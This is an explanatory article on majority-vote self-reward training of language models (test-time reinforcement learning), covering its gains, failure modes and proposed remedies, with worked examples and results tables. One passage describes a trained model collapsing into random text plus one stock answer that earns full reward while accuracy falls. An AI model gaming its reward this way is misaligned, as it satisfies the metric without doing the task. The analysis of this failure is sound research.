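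The labels have to be fresh because old ones don't cover new rumours, and because a model can learn the answers to a test that developers reuse. The experts also need to reach their verdicts without seeing the model's answer or the crowd's, since an expert who asks the same chatbot first may confirm its mistake.

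## When the crowd is the model itself

The shortest feedback loop uses no human labelers. A developer asks a model the same question many times, treats its most common answer as the crowd label, and trains the model to give that answer more often. This is called a *majority-vote reward*, and each round of training has five steps.

1. A program picks a batch of questions without known answers.
2. The model attempts each question many times. It chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can differ.
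3. The program finds the most common final answer to each question.
4. Attempts that reached that answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.
5. An update makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

This can work because there are usually many ways to get a maths problem wrong. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of answers, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. Training can then make the model right most of the time.

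Zuo and colleagues introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) in 2025. It uses this method to train the model on the same questions it has to answer, without showing it the correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the majority answer from 64 attempts was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards.

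Some of the gains probably have little to do with better reasoning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that another model, Qwen-3-4B, scored 0% on AIME 2024, a hard contest, before TTRL and 36.4% after it. If the model had never reached a right answer, the vote would have had no right answers to reward. More likely, it could already solve some of the problems but exceeded the length limit or wrote its answers in a form the grading program couldn't read.

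### Forty-five against forty

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers 15% of the time. In 64 attempts, the common wrong answer gets about 29 votes on average and the right one about 26. Luck can easily reverse such a small lead, but the common wrong answer still gets the most votes about two thirds of the time (splitting ties evenly). With 1,000 attempts, it does so about 96% of the time.

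Each win makes the next one more likely. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.25. Real updates are usually much smaller, so it would take more of them to produce the same change.

| Updates rewarding the wrong answer | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers | Chance that the wrong answer wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 67% |
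| 1 | 51% | 36% | 13% | 90% |
| 2 | 56% | 32% | 12% | 98% |
| 3 | 62% | 28% | 10% | over 99% |

If the right answer happens to win the first vote, it takes the lead, 45% to 41%, and the same process then favours it.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state a general result about this process. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the model is most likely to give to a question $x$. If training maximises a reward of 1 for the most common answer and 0 for every other answer, then

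$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \to 1$$

where $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. If $y^*$ is wrong, the model becomes certain of a wrong answer.

The result treats each question separately and in effect assumes that $y^*$ always wins the vote, which requires a clear lead or a great many attempts. The training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which keeps the probability below 1, but at a typical setting such as 0.001 the difference is negligible.

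### Noise in the vote

More attempts per question can fix only one of the two ways in which a vote goes wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the case where the model's most likely answer is wrong from the case where an unlucky sample produces a different winner. For a question with two possible answers, suppose the model is right with probability $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is positive. With $m$ attempts, the chance of a wrong label is at least

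$$1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over 255 attempts produces the wrong label more than 99% of the time. As with human raters, the votes alone don't show whether the majority is right.

Wang and colleagues therefore try to fix only the unlucky samples, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing version of TTRL in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. But it would still update more strongly toward a wrong answer that won by a wide margin than toward a right answer that won narrowly.

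Luck matters most at the start of training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the second most likely answer overtakes the first. In the simplest version, where changing one answer's score doesn't affect the others, it is approximately

$$\Pr\!\left(Z > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $\zeta_0$ is the natural log of the ratio of the two answers' initial probabilities, or ln(45/40) ≈ 0.12 in the example above. The size of each update is $\eta$, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise in the votes. In one simulation with an update size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, updates a quarter as large would reduce that to about 15%. With smaller updates, random variation in the votes averages out more, so the initial favourite wins more often,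 whether or not it is right.

In a real network, answers share parameters, so making one less likely also changes the probabilities of others. If one of the two leading answers is more closely tied to the unpopular answers, its probability can fall along with theirs. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this effect, they had to inflate the update size by a factor of 12 to 40 for their predictions to match the results.

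They then included the effect in predictions made before training three models on multiple-choice questions. These predictions were better than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Once an answer's probability reached 95%, the question was effectively settled. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of 1,792 such answers was overtaken. A developer could use the predictions to find questions where the leading answers are close and check those against ground truth, but not to detect when a clear leader is wrong.

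### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

Training on many questions at once creates another danger, because a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to all of them. Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem. All its attempts agree, so every attempt earns a reward of 1.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) got a very similar result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards, using 16 questions per step and 32 attempts at each, and tested it on contest problems outside the training data. With two of their three training sets, the model's best scores matched those of a model trained on correct answers, within statistical error. With all three, its peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy.

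On the third set, 17,398 mostly competition-level problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the model's reward rose sharply. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by the same answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on one of the other sets for more than two full passes also caused a collapse.

In a milder failure, accuracy stops improving but doesn't collapse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems. Agreement among the model's attempts quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. TTRL raised the model's score from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 62.7%. That gap exaggerates the difference in reasoning ability, because the second model was trained on the answers to its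 own test and could have memorised some of them.

Whether the method helps seems to depend on what the model learned beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares how Qwen models and Meta's Llama models learn to solve maths, science and graph problems from few examples, wrong labels, or rewards based on their own outputs. Qwen models improved on new maths and science questions under all three conditions. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, quickly reached a high training reward but improved much less on new questions.

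This appears to conflict with a result from Liao and colleagues, who report that TTRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 61.6%. But TTRL trains on the test questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues tested on new ones. A model can become more consistent on a fixed set of questions without getting better at solving others.

Rahman and colleagues found that the models that failed often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. A small Llama model improved under all three conditions after extra pretraining on mathematics and further training on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, both of which supplied good outside data before the model began learning from its own votes. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not produce this improvement.

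### Why wrong votes can still help

In the example with 45% and 40%, training the model on its own votes makes it worse at that question. Yet models trained this way often improve, even on questions where their majority answer was wrong. Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch.

Each question in a batch contributes a change to the model's parameters, and the update is the sum of these changes. In the reported measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. A wrong vote therefore barely affects the model's output on its own question, and wrong votes do serious damage only if many of them push the model in the same direction.

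Suppose the changes for $B$ questions all have length 1, and $\rho$ measures how closely their directions agree on average, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Their sum then has length

$$\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If the directions are unrelated, the length grows only with the square root of $B$, because the changes mostly cancel, but if they have something in common, it eventually grows in proportion to $B$. For one Qwen model, Wilson and colleagues measured a $\rho$ of about 0.022 for correct labels, on questions where the majority was right. Even with a $\rho$ this small, the common part dominates once a batch contains more than about 50 questions. The errors caused by wrong votes had a $\rho$ close to zero.

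The table applies the formula to batches in which 30% of the votes are wrong. It shows the combined size of the errors as a share of the correct update, assuming each error is as large as the change a correct label would produce.

| Questions per update | Errors in unrelated directions | Errors that agree as much as correct labels do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47% | 49% |
| 256 | 21% | 35% |
| 2,560 | 7% | 31% |

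A larger batch helps a great deal when the errors are unrelated, but when they are shared, the share never falls below 30% at any batch size. The real errors were larger than this simple calculation suggests, at 43% of the correct update when training began and 24% after 20 steps.

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by corrupting correct labels. They compared the directions of the resulting updates using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the expected direction unchanged. Flipping the same share according to answer length reduced the cosine to 0.29, and flipping about 31% this way made it slightly negative. When majority votes supplied the labels, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

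They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, with 256 questions per step. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After training on other questions, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model apparently learned something from the training questions that corrected these mistakes, which the argument about a single question cannot explain.

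Training on correct answers still worked better. On all of MATH-500, the majority answer's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with rewards based on the majority vote and to 84.5% with rewards based on correct answers. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap, and the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The result therefore concerns the direction of individual updates and doesn't guarantee that two long training runs will end in the same place.

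The explanation holds only if the batches are large and varied, the labels come from the current version of the model, and the errors are specific to individual questions. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail for widely held misconceptions, or if the model revisits the same questions until its errors build up. Their training runs were short and used a single Qwen model. Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

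Repeated questions could explain some of the failures, since TTRL may train on the same small test dozens of times. They probably don't explain the collapse on DAPO, which began before the first full pass was complete. At 16 questions per step, 600 steps cover only 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. The small batches may have contributed, because 16 questions are too few for unrelated errors to cancel well. Once the model began giving the same stock answer everywhere, its errors were no longer specific to each question, and Wilson and colleagues did not study that stage of training.

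### Bringing in outside evidence

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that scores best. On DAPO, this would preserve about 75% of the final performance of training on correct answers. Early stopping can't correct mistakes the model has already learned, and a test set that is mostly algebra could miss a decline in geometry.

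Liao and colleagues instead try to correct the labels during training. A second language model turns the reasoning in each attempt into a short computer program and runs it. If the result matches the attempt's answer, the attempt gets extra votes.

In the earlier example, suppose the check approves 13 of the 26 attempts with the right answer and only 3 of the 29 with the common wrong answer. If an approved attempt counts as five votes and any other attempt as one, the right answer wins by 78 to 41. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in their experiments.

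| Model | Test | Before training | Majority vote | With program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 32.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 43.9 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

The checks helped in every case, but the improvement on MATH-500 was small. The gains on AIME were larger, but the test has only 30 problems, so five percentage points amount to one and a half problems. The program can catch a wrong multiplication, but if the second model misreads the problem in the same way as the first, the program will confirm the mistake. It would also be hard to write a program that checks whether a politician said something.

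Other remedies use only the model's own outputs. Zhang and colleagues reward attempts whose intermediate steps point towards their final answer, because correct attempts usually settle on an answer sooner. In their experiments, this reward stayed accurate for longer than a majority vote, but the trained models scored only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than models trained with TTRL. A model that has learned a popular myth may settle on it as quickly as on a fact.

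Yang, Xia and colleagues give less weight in training to questions on which nearly all the model's attempts agree. Combined with weighting votes by the model's confidence, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on another set of contest problems from 52.3% with TTRL to 56.5%. Training on correct answers raised it to 82.6%. The lower weight slows the model's convergence on one answer but doesn't indicate which answer is right. It also reduces training on easy questions, where near-unanimous attempts are usually correct.

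### Sixty-four attempts and sixty-four people

The batch calculation also applies to human crowds, because it doesn't depend on where the labels come from. It helps explain why random errors in human crowd labels harm a model less than shared ones. Wilson and colleagues did not test this on human labels. Their closest test used a reward model that favoured the same kinds of answer on every question. Its updates were slightly but measurably off course, with a cosine of 0.98.

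The main difference from a human crowd is that all 64 votes come from one model, and each update changes every later vote. For a given question, the attempts are independent in Condorcet's sense, but the model may be wrong about that question. People who lose a vote usually still disagree the next day, whereas training on the model's majority answer makes the minority answer rarer, and eventually the model may stop producing it. If the minority answer was right, even a vote that rewarded it would then have no attempts to reward.

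People can also get evidence from outside the vote. Someone who rated a note on the Los Angeles election could open the county's website and change their mind. American geologists came to accept continental drift because new evidence kept coming from the sea floor. A model that trains only on its own votes can apply what it learns on one question to another, but it gets no new evidence about the world unless the developer supplies some, for example through a tool.

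This difference is a matter of degree. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of these methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they rely less on independent evidence. Human raters who all consult the same chatbot are closer to the model's situation, though each could still check a claim independently.

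Majority voting may also work less well for fact-checking than for the mathematics in most of these experiments. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so a model's mistakes are often split among them. When a claim must be labelled "true" or "false", all the mistakes go to the same wrong label.
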